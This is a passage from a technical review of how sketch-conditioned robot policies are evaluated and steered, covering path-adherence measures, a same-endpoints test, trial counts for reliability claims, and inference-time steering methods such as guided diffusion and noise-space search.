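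The researchers compare two step scores, 84.4% for carrying out the right command and 76.9% for keeping to the line, and conclude that the robot often picks the right command but follows the exact geometry less often. The second score covers only successful segments, so the robot carried out the command and kept to the line in about 65% of all segments, which makes the gap about 20 points instead of 7.5.

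Multiplying the step scores also gives a poor estimate of the task scores on long routes. A long sketch has at least six corners and so at least seven segments. If segments failed independently, at most about 30% of long tasks would have no failed step, and only about 5% would keep to the line throughout. The reported figures are 46.7% and 33.5%, so either failures cluster in certain tasks or the judges accepted tasks in which a step went wrong.

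### How much of the score comes from the sketch

If the bend in the vase scene were only 4 cm high, a robot that drove straight would stay within a 5 cm band. An adherence score therefore needs a comparison with a robot that doesn't receive the sketch.

In *AnyUser*, the sketch raised task completion from 32.1% to 60.9% and more than doubled the share of tasks that met the strict adherence standard, from 20.2% to 48.4%. But even without the sketch, the judges found that the robot had kept to the line in 63% of the tasks it completed, compared with 79% for the full system.

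Part of that 63% may come from easy routes and wide bands, and part from the sketch itself, because the comparison doesn't remove it completely. The default text prompt contains the length and change of direction of the current segment, and the control loop still works through the drawn segments one by one. If those parts stayed in place, the network still received information from the sketch without seeing the drawing, and the sketch would contribute more than the figures suggest.

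The seven commands also limit how closely a robot can follow the sketch. Under the rules in the default prompt, any turn below 67.5 degrees becomes a turn of 45 degrees, and this includes the 67.4-degree bend round the vase. A robot that reached the corner on course and then drove straight for the remaining 36 cm would end up 14 cm from the destination, unless something corrected its heading. That error is inside the band for floors but well outside the band for tables.

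The researchers tested finer and coarser commands on the long sketches:

| Commands | Task completion | Strict task adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Turns of 90° only, 10 cm steps | 42.3% | 28.1% |
| Turns of 45° and 90°, 5 cm steps (standard) | 46.7% | 33.5% |
| Turns of 22.5°, 45° and 90°, 2.5 cm steps | 45.6% | 35.4% |
| Any angle, 5 cm steps | 44.1% | 34.2% |

With finer turns, adherence rose by 1.9 points and completion fell by 1.1. The researchers explain that finer commands make longer sequences, which give small errors more chances to add up. The differences are small and could be noise, but the choice between the second and third rows depends on whether the designer cares more about completion, which favors the standard commands, or the route, which favors the finer ones.

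The same build-up of errors probably explains why robots do worse on long sketches. In a sample of failed long tasks, 58% failed in the last third of the route. A robot is therefore likely to follow a detour less closely near the end of a long path than near the beginning.

### How far to trust the AnyUser figures

The researchers relied on human judges for the scores because a freehand sketch can express an intention that an automatic score would miss. That is reasonable for a task such as mopping around a table, where the area matters more than the exact line. But most of the scores come from simulation, where the robot's position is known at every moment, so the researchers could also have computed a mean deviation or a Fréchet distance. They report neither, nor how often two judges agreed.

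The error bars don't show how much the results varied in the experiments. The figure captions describe them as "simulated standard error", reflecting the variation that the researchers expected. The text still cites the short bars as a sign of low variance.

One of the averages also looks wrong. An appendix gives an overall completion rate of 74.2% for a version that completed 74.8% of short, 60.0% of medium and 46.4% of long tasks, which would require at least 96% of the tasks to be short. The main comparison gives an overall rate of 60.9%. Adherence was lower on longer sketches in every type of room, from living rooms to staircases, so that pattern is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

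Evidence on adherence is more limited for real robots. In one study, 32 people, including older adults and people with little technical experience, drew instructions for mopping around a table and wiping part of a tabletop. The robots completed between 85.7% and 96.4% of the tasks, depending on the group. An expert also rated from 1 to 5 how well the motion matched the drawing, and the group averages ranged from 3.8 to 4.4.

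These ratings are encouraging, but they can't be converted into centimetres. The same expert also saw whether the task succeeded, which could have influenced the rating of the path. The paper doesn't report strict adherence for the real robots, so the table-wiping trials don't show how often the arm stayed within the 5 cm band.

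## Whether a sketch can make a robot go around an object

A line drawn around a vase specifies both the cup's destination and the path it should take. MolmoAct's bowl trial showed that a drawn trace can change the destination. Lee and colleagues call a policy steerable if a user's instructions can change its behaviour, so a robot that switches bowls qualifies even if it uses only the endpoints of the line.

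Written instructions usually don't specify the robot's route. *Quantile Head for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) includes two simulated demonstrations with the same starting image and the same instruction, to put a can of soup in a basket. A box 19 cm tall blocks the direct approach, and the hand goes left of it in one demonstration and right in the other. Both put the can in the basket. A sketch should specify which way to go, and changing only the sketch would test whether the robot follows it.

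### The same-endpoints test

In the vase scene, the cup starts at (0, 0), the goal is (60, 0) and the vase stands at (30, 0). The researcher draws one line that turns behind the vase at (30, 20) and another that turns in front of it at (30, −20), with the same grasp and release markers on both. The robot runs each sketch many times in shuffled order, and the researcher resets the objects after every run and logs the hand's position. If the robot passes the vase on the drawn side, the line must have determined the route, because nothing else changed. A third line could go over the vase, but only for a policy that receives height, since a 2D line over the vase can look the same as one behind it.

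The test also needs a control run in the same scene, with no sketch or with a direct line, because some policies avoid visible objects unprompted. In two runs in *InfraVLA* (2026), a mobile robot that also received images from fixed cameras around it walked round an obstacle and reached the object named in the instruction. The demonstrations used to adapt its policy contained no obstacle avoidance, so the researchers attribute the behaviour to earlier training. If someone had drawn a line round the obstacle, the line would have seemed to cause the detour.

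Other policies don't avoid obstacles. *Cairn* (Kratimenos, Daniilidis and Chatzipantazis, 2026) tested π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model, on a real robot arm. The robot put a cube in a bowl in 10 of 10 trials when the path was free and in 0 of 10 when a box stood in the way. It either ran the cube into the box or pushed the box aside.

For a policy that also takes a sentence, the control can be the sentence without a sketch. RT-Trajectory takes no sentence, so without a sketch it has no task. Its control could be a sketch with the two gripper markers and no line, or one with a direct line through the vase. The first looks unlike anything in its training data, and the second directs the robot into the vase, so both are worth running.

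The table shows what four imaginary policies would do. The third one happens to prefer the far side of the vase.

| How the policy uses the sketch | Line behind the vase | Line in front of the vase | Direct line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the whole line | goes behind | goes in front | hits the vase |
| Uses the line only to choose a side | goes behind | goes in front | goes round on either side |
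| Uses only the endpoints and avoids objects | goes behind | goes behind | goes behind |
| Uses only the endpoints and doesn't avoid objects | hits the vase | hits the vase | hits the vase |

A researcher who tests only the line behind the vase can't tell the first three policies apart. Adding the line in front distinguishes the third policy from the first two. The researcher can then tell the first two apart, without risking the vase, by drawing bends of 15, 20 and 30 cm on the same side and checking whether the executed path widens with them.

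A robot won't take exactly the same path twice, even with the same sketch, so researchers have to compare the sketch's effect with this ordinary variation. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, made a similar comparison for a system in which one model plans a series of target positions and another turns each target into movement. They replaced each target with the robot's current position and kept the camera images, the written instruction and the random noise fixed. The actions changed only 0.6% as much as they did when the researchers resampled the noise, and the success rate stayed at 91.0% over 500 simulated runs, so the second model was ignoring the planned targets.

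Xie and colleagues then gave the target a more direct path into the second model and retrained it. The change in the actions rose to 42.6% of the noise effect, and erasing the targets now lowered the success rate by 7.4 percentage points. In a cruder version the change reached 348%, but that model relied so heavily on the target that it made little use of the camera images, and it completed only 15% of its tasks. A same-endpoints test should therefore report task success alongside the effect of the sketch.

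The comparable figure for drawn routes is the typical gap between runs with different sketches, divided by the typical gap between runs with the same sketch. If the hand's position halfway along differs by 40 cm between two sketches and by 2 cm between repeated runs of one sketch, the ratio is 20. A ratio near 1 would mean the drawn route has no measurable effect.

### A detour with an invisible reason

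Suppose the robot slides the cup along the table, and instead of the vase there is a patch of clear water that the camera image doesn't show, with a radius of 10 cm and its centre at (30, 0). The cup has a radius of 4 cm, so its centre has to stay at least 14 cm from the middle of the patch. The line through (30, 20) stays at least 16.6 cm from the middle, so the cup misses the water.

This version is a cleaner test of the sketch, because the policy's own obstacle avoidance can't cause the detour. With a direct line, the robot should go straight through the patch. If it goes around the patch when given the bent line, the line caused the detour. The researcher doesn't need water and can simply choose a zone on the table, keep it secret from the people who draw the control sketches, and check the log afterwards.

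It is also a harder test, because nothing in the camera image indicates that the robot should turn. The robot has to swing at least 16 cm out to keep the cup dry, so it can cut the drawn corner by only 4 cm. A policy that has learned to halve such bends would drag the cup through the water. Policies can learn to do this when researchers jitter the training sketches.

Someone who relies on the sketch here can't count on the robot to notice a mistake. The restricted zones in *Physical AI for Intralogistics* may pose the same problem, since a zone marked on a planner's map can look like ordinary floor.

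### What RT-Trajectory's demonstrations show

The best evidence that RT-Trajectory uses the route comes from its winding tabletop runs, since a policy that used only the endpoints would have moved straight between them. Gu and colleagues did these runs, among other tests, in four unfamiliar rooms in two new buildings. They don't mention any obstacle that forced the turns, so these runs resemble the wet-patch test more than the vase test.

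In the office-chair test, the policy kept the gripper open when the sketch had no closing marker. This is weaker evidence about routes, because a marker is either present or absent, while a policy can follow a route more or less closely. The camera also showed a chair instead of one of the kitchen items from training, which may have contributed to the open gripper.

Gu and colleagues also write that changing the sketch changes the policy's behaviour in a "reproducible manner". Their example is a robot that has to place an apple on the middle or top level of a stand. In each case they changed only the sketch, and the robot failed with the original and succeeded with the improved one. This comes close to a same-endpoints test, but they judged the runs by where the apple ended up, not by the route.

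The apple example also gives a reason not to take the line too literally. Gu and colleagues advise users to draw a peak above the target. The peak may simply show the motion needed, because a hand has to lift an apple above a shelf before setting it down. It could also correct for a policy that doesn't reach as high as the line. In that case, users are drawing partly to get the right result, rather than just to show the path they want the hand to follow.

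Comparing the drawn line with the robot's logged hand path could distinguish these explanations. Suppose the shelf is 30 cm high and the line peaks at 45 cm. If the hand also peaks at about 45 cm, the policy is following the line. If it peaks at 33 cm, the user has to exaggerate the line's height. Gu and colleagues don't report this comparison.

Adjusting a sketch to change the robot's path is useful when a few failed attempts are acceptable. Someone who wants a 20 cm bend and gets 12 cm can draw 30 cm next time, but at the wet patch, the first failed attempt ruins the cup. An adjustment that works on one trained policy may also fail on another. In some scenes, the spare policy that Gu and colleagues used to tune their sketches never succeeded, but the evaluated policies, trained from different random seeds, sometimes did.

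These qualitative demonstrations show that a drawn line can bend the robot's path, but Gu and colleagues don't report how often the robot followed a winding line. Their runs in the new rooms also needed "little to moderate" adjustment of the sketches. They don't report a controlled test of several routes between the same two points.

### Tests of alternative routes in later work

The bread-handover experiment by Wang, Huang and colleagues comes closest to the test in its design, because they replaced a sketch with one on the other side of a barrier and kept everything else fixed. But they only compared the movements predicted at a single moment, without moving the robot.

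Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, trained a policy that accepts a route as a text list of pixel positions for the gripper to pass through. It also accepts commands that give a task, a single motion or a point. A person who could choose freely among these commands, and change them at intervals of two seconds or more, got the robot to complete nearly all of its tasks. With only one type of command allowed, routes and points worked best for unfamiliar objects. These results measure task success, and because the person could keep issuing new commands, they don't show whether the robot would follow a single bent route to its end.

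The Cairn system comes closer to the vase scene, but it doesn't use a drawn sketch. A small model generates several possible routes for the object in the gripper, a program selects one, and a steering method guides π0.5 towards it. The model's training data included routes to the left of, to the right of and over an obstacle. In simulation, the model proposed an average of 3.4 distinct routes among 16 samples, whereas a version trained without these alternatives proposed only one.

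With the box in the way, the steered robot succeeded in 9 of 10 real trials, versus 0 of 10 for π0.5 alone. This is good evidence that a route can steer a policy around an object it would otherwise hit, and it includes the control run that RT-Trajectory's demonstrations lack. But the program selects routes partly by how well they match the motion π0.5 had already planned. Nobody asked the robot to pass the box on the left in one trial and on the right in another, so the result doesn't show that a user could choose the side.

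A simulated slalom in *Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates* (2026) does specify a route. A robot hand has to pass six pillars, and touching one ends the run. A run succeeds only if the hand crosses the finish in the prescribed corridor. Each model gets 300 runs, 30 for each of 10 random seeds. However, the policy receives the corridor as a label, and choosing a corridor at the finish is partly choosing a destination. The same success rule would suit drawn lines if it also required the hand to pass each pillar on the same side as the line.

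Navigation research shows that a robot can reach its goal without closely following the intended path. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (2026) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed written directions through simulated buildings. The researchers scored each path for its agreement with a reference path, with 100% being a perfect match. The median for successful runs was about 91%, but 22 of the 244 successes (9%) scored below 50%, and one run stopped 0.7 m from the goal with a score of 27.5%. If a reference path had led around a wet patch, the success rate would not have shown whether the robot avoided it.

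### How many trials "reliably" takes

Before the test, the researcher has to decide what counts as a failure, for example passing on the wrong side, touching the vase or leaving the tolerance band. If the robot fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a robot fails in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing no failures is 5.1% in 58 runs and 4.8% in 59. A researcher therefore needs 59 runs without a failure to exclude a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence.

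| Runs without a failure | Failure rates excluded with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | above 26% |
| 15 | above 18% |
| 20 | above 14% |
| 30 | above 10% |
| 59 | 5% or more |
| 299 | 1% or more |

Even if a robot went the right way in all fifteen runs, the number Lee and colleagues gave each method in the bowl trial, it could still go the wrong way in one run out of six on average. The steered robot in Cairn failed once in ten trials with the box, which rules out only failure rates above 39%.

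Requiring zero failures can reject good policies. A policy that fails in 1% of runs has a 55% chance of completing 59 runs without a failure. Allowing one failure raises the number of runs needed to 93, but the same policy then passes 76% of the time. The researcher has to choose both numbers beforehand, because adding runs after a failure until the result looks good weakens the guarantee.

The 59 runs are for one condition. If the researcher spreads them over lines behind, in front of and over the vase, each route gets about 20 runs, and 20 clean runs exclude only rates above 14% for that route. Testing all three routes separately takes 177 runs, plus the controls. At two minutes each, including putting the objects back, 177 runs take about six hours, so the time needed doesn't explain why researchers skip the test.

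Showing that the sketch has some influence takes far fewer runs. If the control goes behind the vase as often as in front of it, a policy that ignores the sketch has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the drawn side ten times in a row. A researcher could show this influence in an afternoon, but a user who puts a hand near the vase needs evidence from the larger number of runs.

### What a pass would leave open

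A pass applies to the scenes and drawings that the researcher sampled. Repeating one person's line 59 times in one scene measures how reliably the robot follows that line there. The 59 runs give some evidence about ordinary use if several people each draw their own line and the vase's position changes slightly between runs.

Even a good result over varied runs may not carry over to a new place. *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026) reports a navigation policy that succeeded in 19 of 20 runs that started in its training region, and in 0 of 20 that started from new places in the kitchen of the same house. Kratimenos and colleagues found a similar gap for π0.5, which completed 96.5% of the standard simulated tasks but only 24.5% once they moved the objects and added obstacles. They tested π0.5 without a sketch, and a drawn line might help it in new layouts. Still, a user in a new kitchen would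 need to test the policy there before relying on the line.

If the control run shows that the robot prefers to go behind the vase, 59 clean runs with the line drawn behind it don't show whether the sketch had any effect. Only runs with the line in front can test that.

Some policies never use a whole type of route, even when it is available. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes policies that learned by trial and error to move a robot hand past pillars. The hand could have passed over the pillars at any height above 21 cm, but no policy ever did this. The researchers scripted 75 such routes for each of 12 goals and found that even the best ones usually earned less reward than the learned route, partly because they took longer. A user who drew a line over the pillars would therefore be asking for a motion that the policies had learned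 to avoid.

A policy's usual behaviour can also change how it follows an instruction. When Chen and colleagues told their robot to "move left", it moved left towards an object rather than just left. That is often what the user wants, but on an empty table with a wet patch, there may be no object at the corner of the sketch for the hand to move towards.

*DeRail* measures how far a robot's habit extends by shifting the gripper slightly from its usual position during a task and replacing the instruction with "remain still". In a range of positions, the robot carried on with the task anyway. A similar test for sketches would start the hand on its usual route, switch the sketch to a line on the other side of the vase, and record how late the switch can come before the robot ignores it.

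## Ways to enforce a sketch while the robot is acting

The most direct way to make a robot follow a line is to bypass the learned policy. An inverse-kinematics planner takes a list of hand positions, computes the joint angles that put the hand at each one, and moves the arm through them in order. It uses no camera images, so objects on the table don't change the planned path.

### Executing the path literally

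Gu and colleagues ran a planner of this kind on the same paths they drew as sketches for RT-Trajectory. The table gives the average success rates.

| Source of the paths | Planner | Policy, 2D sketch | Policy, sketch with height colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos of human hands | 39% | 76% | 88% |
| Code written by a language model | 60% | 50% | 58% |

The planner did far worse than the policy on the video paths, even at its published 39%, which is higher than its rates on the individual tasks imply. On the language model's paths, the two did about equally well. Path quality probably explains the difference, since the planner carried every error in the video paths into the grasp, while the language model wrote exact positions.

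Suppose a gripper picks up a cup if it arrives within 3 cm of the right place, and the path's error along each axis of the table follows a normal distribution. A robot that follows the path exactly succeeds 99% of the time if the standard deviation is 1 cm, 68% if it is 2 cm, and 25% if it is 4 cm. A policy that also receives camera images of the cup can correct part of the error. The 2-point gap on the precise paths is too small to show that following them strictly helped, but letting the policy deviate had no visible benefit there either.

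Both sources in the table also supply the hand's orientation, which the planner needs. A line drawn by a person doesn't include it, so executing the line literally requires getting the orientation from elsewhere. The planner also can't react if the cup moves, although Gu and colleagues point out that some classical methods replan while the robot moves.

A designer could combine the planner and the policy, with the planner following the line across open table and the policy taking over within, say, 10 cm of the object to be grasped. That would keep the bend round the vase exact and still let the policy correct the grasp. The designer would have to choose the handover point, and the policy would have to start from hand positions that may not appear in its training data.

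### Steering a policy that has never seen a sketch

Inference-time steering pushes a trained policy's output towards what the user wants while the robot runs, without retraining. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions* with policies trained without sketches.

Their main policy is a diffusion policy, which generates a short path of future positions from random noise. It starts with a path made of random positions. A network predicts which part of the current path is noise, the program removes some of that noise, and this repeats until a clean path remains. Different starting noise gives different paths, so if demonstrators went round the vase on both sides, the policy can generate either route.

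The program scores each generated path τ against the sketch z with

ξ(τ, z) = Σ ‖sₜ − zₜ‖,

where sₜ is the position at step t of the generated path and zₜ the position at the same step of the sketch. If the two have different numbers of steps, the program resamples the sketch evenly. With three points per path, a sketch through (0, 0), (30, 20) and (60, 0) gives the direct path a score of 20 and the route in front of the vase a score of 40. Lower is better.

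Like other measures that pair points by time, the formula penalises a robot that is on the line but late. It also requires 3D positions, which a line on one camera image doesn't give.

Wang and colleagues compared six ways of generating a path:

- *Random sampling* takes a path from the policy without using the sketch. It is the baseline.
- *Output perturbation* replaces the first few positions with the user's and lets the policy generate the rest from there.
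- *Post-hoc ranking* generates a batch of paths and keeps the one with the lowest ξ.
- *Biased initialisation* starts the denoising from a noisy copy of the sketch instead of pure noise.
- *Guided diffusion* changes every denoising step. It computes the direction in which ξ falls fastest and adds a push that way, multiplied by a weight called the guide ratio.
- *Stochastic sampling* adds the same push but takes several steps at each noise level before moving to the next.

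In all of these the sketch is a preference, and the guide ratio works like the weight on deviation.

### Why guided diffusion and stochastic sampling differ

Let p(τ) be the probability that the policy generates path τ, and let q(τ) be proportional to exp(−ξ(τ, z)), so that q is high for paths near the sketch. A path that is both likely under the policy and close to the sketch has a high product p · q. The gradient of log(p · q) is the gradient of log p plus the gradient of log q, so adding the two gradients seems sufficient to steer the robot toward such paths.

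Denoising works through a series of noisy versions of p, one for each noise level. Each version is the next one with some noise added, so a denoising step moves a path correctly from one to the next. Multiplying every version by q breaks this relation. A single step then leaves the path short of its new target, and the errors build up.

Wang and colleagues describe the result of guided diffusion as approximately a weighted sum of the policy and sketch distributions, so a path can be likely if it suits either one. Stochastic sampling repeats the denoising step with fresh noise at the same level, four times in their maze experiment, which lets the path settle closer to the product of the two distributions before the noise level drops.

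Suppose a user carelessly draws a line that turns at (30, 5), which would take the cup into the vase. The policy can take two routes, one behind the vase and one in front, and is more likely to take the one in front. Let ξ be the gap at the turn, in units of 5 cm.

| Turn | Policy | Sketch preference | Equal-weight sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the vase, (30, 20) | 30% | 5% | 17% | 76% |
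| Into the vase, (30, 5) | 0% | 95% | 47% | 0% |
| In front of the vase, (30, −20) | 70% | 1% | 35% | 24% |

With the sum, the cup hits the vase nearly half the time. With the product, it never does, and it usually takes the safe route nearest the drawing.

The same property makes the product unsuitable for some sketches. If the policy gives a drawn detour zero probability, so does the product, at any guide ratio. A learned policy rarely gives exactly zero, so a higher ratio can make a rare route more likely. If 2% of the policy's paths swing out to (30, 20) and the rest go straight, a sketch of the swing raises its share to 53% with the units above, and to 98% if the guide ratio doubles. A higher ratio may still not produce a bend that no demonstrator made.

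### Alignment and collisions in a maze

For the maze experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a diffusion policy on 4 million steps of collision-free movement between random places. They paired each of 100 starting places with a sketch that might run through walls, then generated 32 paths per sketch. The distances are in the maze's own units.

| Method | Average distance from the sketch | Distance of the closest path | Paths that collided |
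|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.28 | 0.27 | 1% |
| Output perturbation | 0.28 | 0.16 | 2% |
| Post-hoc ranking | 0.28 | 0.16 | 1% |
| Biased initialisation | 0.14 | 0.11 | 6% |
| Guided diffusion | 0.18 | 0.11 | 6% |
| Stochastic sampling | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1% |

Stochastic sampling more than halved the average distance without adding collisions. Ranking left the average unchanged because it only selects among paths the policy has already generated.

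A second policy barely responded to the sketch. Ranking its 32 paths left its distance from the sketch at 0.26 because the paths were almost identical. Overwriting its first positions didn't reduce the distance either, and raised its collision rate from 16% to 35%. How well steering works therefore depends on how much the policy's own behaviour varies.

In the paper, "constraint satisfaction" means that the robot avoids collisions and completes its task. In the maze, stochastic sampling satisfied the constraints in 99% of paths and guided diffusion in 94%. These figures don't measure whether the robot followed the sketch. The method may depart from the sketch to satisfy the constraints, so a path that leaves it to avoid a wall is the intended result.

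The policy learned about walls only from the demonstrations, so it gives low probability both to routes through walls and to routes across open floor that demonstrators happened to avoid. Stochastic sampling may therefore bend a drawn route away from either.

### Choosing the block, choosing the bowl

In the second experiment, users steered a simulated arm that was stacking four blocks. They watched what the policy would do unaided, then drew a 3D line with a virtual-reality system. A trial counted as aligned if the generated path closest to the sketch led to the intended block.

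The third experiment used a real toy kitchen, where the robot put a bowl in a microwave or a sink. Wang and colleagues trained the policy on 60 demonstrations of each task. After the robot started one skill, users tried to switch it to another by clicking a point on the camera image or pushing the arm, rather than by drawing a sketch.

| Experiment and method | Intended choice | Execution succeeded | Both |
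|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, ranking | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Blocks, guided diffusion for the first half of the denoising | 83% | 84% | 67% |
| Blocks, guided diffusion throughout | 86% | 15% | 15% |
| Kitchen, no steering | 38% | 90% | 34% |
| Kitchen, guided diffusion, clicked point | 37% | 82% | 32% |
| Kitchen, stochastic sampling, clicked point | 71% | 73% | 55% |
| Kitchen, pushing the arm | 89% | 37% | 30% |

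In the block test, the two versions of guided diffusion chose the right block about equally often. When guidance continued to the end of denoising, the arm moved along a curve like the drawn one but usually failed to handle the block. When guidance stopped halfway, the policy finished denoising alone and produced a straight path to the right block, like the paths in its training data. That version scored far better even though it abandoned the drawn route, because the score counts only which block the robot went to and whether it handled the block.

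In the kitchen, stochastic sampling raised the share of trials in which the robot made the right choice and executed it successfully from 34% to 55%. Pushing the arm gave the user the most control but also led to the most failures. In 59% of those trials, the robot switched to the intended skill and then failed at it, probably because the push left the hand in a position that the demonstrations didn't cover.

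Wang and colleagues list the computing time that sampling requires as a limitation and suggest training a new policy that takes the user's input directly. Such a policy would respond faster, but how closely it followed the sketch would again depend on its training.

### How far a push can take a policy

Guided diffusion can produce a path that the policy would not generate alone. In the block experiment, it produced plans that were missing from the unsteered batch, which ranking could not do. The policy may still be unable to finish the task from there.

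*VG-Steer* (Bucker, Anantharam and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a real arm that had learned to put cables in a bag from 28 demonstrations. The reference was an earlier successful run instead of a sketch. A program recorded how the distances between the gripper and the objects changed during that run, then steered new runs towards the same distances. The researchers then placed the cable farther and farther from its training positions, measuring the shift in standard deviations.

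| Position of the cable | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 standard deviations away | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| 2 to 4.5 | 8 of 27 | 17 of 27 |
| More than 4.5 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The middle row is good evidence that steering widens the region where a policy works, since chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Bucker and colleagues also observed that in the failed steered runs, steering still brought the hand over the cable, but the policy couldn't grasp there. Similarly, if a sketch leads the hand far from familiar positions, the robot could follow the route and still fail the task.

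Success also depends on the strength of the push. On simulated tasks with changed goals and positions, the unsteered policy succeeded in 26.3% of runs. A fixed-size push lowered that to 23.8%. Choosing the size at each step, and using none when no push would help, raised it to 35.0%, and a further correction to the push raised it to 37.5%.

### Picking the best of several proposed actions

Ranking a policy's proposed actions against the sketch needs no access to the policy's internal steps, so it works with almost any policy that gives varied outputs. Zhang and Shah (2026) use this method in *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*. At the start of a task, a model that takes images and text draws a trace on the first camera image. The policy then repeatedly proposes five short stretches of movement. Each time, a program projects all five onto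 the image, and the robot carries out the one closest to the trace.

Zhang and Shah report that, over 1,160 trials, this raised success rates by an average of 12.6% in simulation and 35% on real robots. These figures measure task success, not how closely the robot followed the trace. A model generated the trace from the instruction, but the program would score a user's line the same way.

It would also have the ambiguity of a flat line. The score uses the distance to the nearest part of the trace, so moving backward along the line scores as well as moving forward, and the policy has to provide the forward movement.

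Selecting among a policy's proposals cannot produce a route that the policy would never propose, which Zhang and Shah name as a limit of their method. Selection can also miss rare routes. If 2% of the policy's proposals go around an empty patch of table, the chance that at least one of five proposals does so is about 10%, and with eight proposals it is about 15%. In Zhang and Shah's simulations, success stopped improving at about eight proposals.

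Small differences can still add up, because the robot chooses again after every stretch. If the proposals differ sideways by a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, the best of five lies on average 0.6 cm further out than the policy's usual movement. Each stretch lasts about half a second, so a robot that takes four seconds to reach the bend could drift about 4 cm outwards if the policy doesn't steer back, compared with the 20 cm the user drew.

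Zhang and Shah also retrained the policy on its own successful selected runs. In simulation, this raised the average success rate by 9.7% without any selection at run time. Retraining only on runs that stayed near a drawn line, instead of on successful ones, might make rare routes more common, but the policy would first have to produce a few of them.

### Inserting the user's direction into the action

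Some vision-language-action models generate an action as a series of tokens, as a language model generates text. Chan and Kao (2026), in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, use this to let a person nudge the robot with a keyboard. Pressing a key sets a velocity for the robot's hand in one of six directions. A program converts this to joint velocities and then to tokens, and begins the action with the first few tokens. The model generates the rest.

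This is effective because, in the model the researchers used, early tokens describe the slow, overall shape of a movement and later tokens describe its fine detail. The researchers placed four blocks around a bowl, gave an instruction that could apply to any of them, and inserted tokens pointing at one.

| Tokens inserted | Robot took the intended block | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.72 |
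| 2 | 100% | 0.66 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.60 |
| 6 | 94% | 0.56 |

Path efficiency is the straight-line distance divided by the distance travelled. Inserting more tokens gave the user more influence but made the hand overshoot more.

In a study with seven users, steering raised the success rate from 10.0% to 72.5% on a task of putting a banana in a drawer and closing the drawer. On a task of swapping two sponges, which gave partial credit for each sponge moved, the score rose from 16.7% to 93.8%. The unsteered robot never completed the swap. The users watched and corrected the robot throughout, so these figures measure the combined performance of person and policy.

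Token insertion can start a movement the policy would not have generated, because the inserted tokens, unlike those used in selection, don't have to come from the policy's proposals. On two commands, the robot picked up the wrong block every time without steering and the right one every time with inserted tokens. But the policy still generates the remaining tokens, so the robot can return to its usual movement as soon as the user stops inserting tokens.

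Chan and Kao say that any simple signal that converts to a velocity could replace the keyboard. A drawn line could provide that signal if a program kept computing the direction from the robot's hand to the next point on the line. They tested only the keyboard, so the results don't show how closely a robot would follow a long bend in a drawn line. The method also has no check for obstacles beyond what the policy has learned.

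### Searching for a movement that satisfies limits

*Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies* (Chen, Ruan and Kingston, 2026) presents INSPO, a method that aims to satisfy limits before the robot moves. It works with policies that turn random noise into a sequence of actions in one step. INSPO starts from several random inputs, predicts the movement each would cause, and adjusts the inputs to reduce any violation of the limits. Among the inputs whose next movements satisfy all limits, it picks the one it changed least.

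The researchers added obstacles that weren't in the demonstrations and, in one task, a requirement to keep a can upright. Each cell in the table gives the success rate, then the share of runs that broke a limit. For the pushing task, the first figure is instead the average share of the target covered, counting any run that broke a limit as zero. The row for guided generation shows its most successful setting.

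| Method | Pushing a block | Moving a can | Ten tasks with a vision-language-action model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 15% / 76% | 6% / 94% | 8% / 92% |
| Best of 32 proposals | 29% / 54% | 12% / 86% | 6% / 94% |
| Changing the action directly | 47% / 28% | 90% / 8% | 60% / 14% |
| Guided generation | 66% / 2% | 90% / 6% | 60% / 18% |
| Search over the noise (*INSPO*) | 69% / 0% | 90% / 0% | 82% / 2% |

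When a real arm had to lift a block past an obstacle, the search succeeded in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 4 for choosing the best of 32 proposals and 2 for the unsteered policy. Both of the search's failures were collisions.

Picking among proposals worked poorly in these tests but better for Zhang and Shah. Their policy could often do the tasks, and selection removed the bad attempts. Here an obstacle blocked the usual route, so there were few good proposals to pick from.

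*INSPO* can find rare movements more efficiently than random sampling, but it can't produce a route that the policy can't generate, because every candidate passes through the policy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the robot needs a fail-safe for when no candidate satisfies the limits.

The experiments didn't use sketches, but a drawn line could be added to the method as another limit, for instance that the hand stays within 5 cm of it. The sketch would then be a constraint instead of a preference. It would apply even where the camera shows no reason for it, which would help the user with the invisible wet patch. In the tests with the vision-language-action model, the robot avoided obstacles about as well when they were missing from its camera images as when they were visible, because the search received their positions separately.

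### Rules that rank the sketch against other aims

A designer can also decide in advance which aim takes priority when two conflict. *AnyUser* does this with a fixed rule for obstacles. The robot drives along each drawn segment in 5 cm steps and checks after each step for anything within 30 cm ahead. If it detects something, it stops and estimates the free height underneath. It drives under if that height exceeds 1 m, and otherwise abandons the segment and starts the next one.

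This puts avoiding a collision first, keeping to the line second, and finishing the task last. The published procedure has no step for driving around an obstacle, so the robot leaves part of the floor unmopped when its path is blocked. That order makes sense if the user drew the line to avoid a hidden hazard, but less sense if they just want a clean floor. When the robot sweeps an area, though, it resumes from the next lane and misses only the blocked part.

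The rule can also leave most of a sketch undone. Suppose a user draws a straight 2 m line and a box stands 90 cm along it. The robot halts at 60 cm and skips to the next segment, which points the same way. It advances 5 cm, detects the box again and halts. The same happens on the last segment, so the robot ends at 70 cm.

If the drawn line turned left at 1 m instead, the robot would turn at 60 cm. Unless other software corrected its position, the rest of its path would run 40 cm from the line, outside the 25 cm band that the judges used for mopping. The height threshold would also keep it from going under most tables, whose tops are lower than 1 m.

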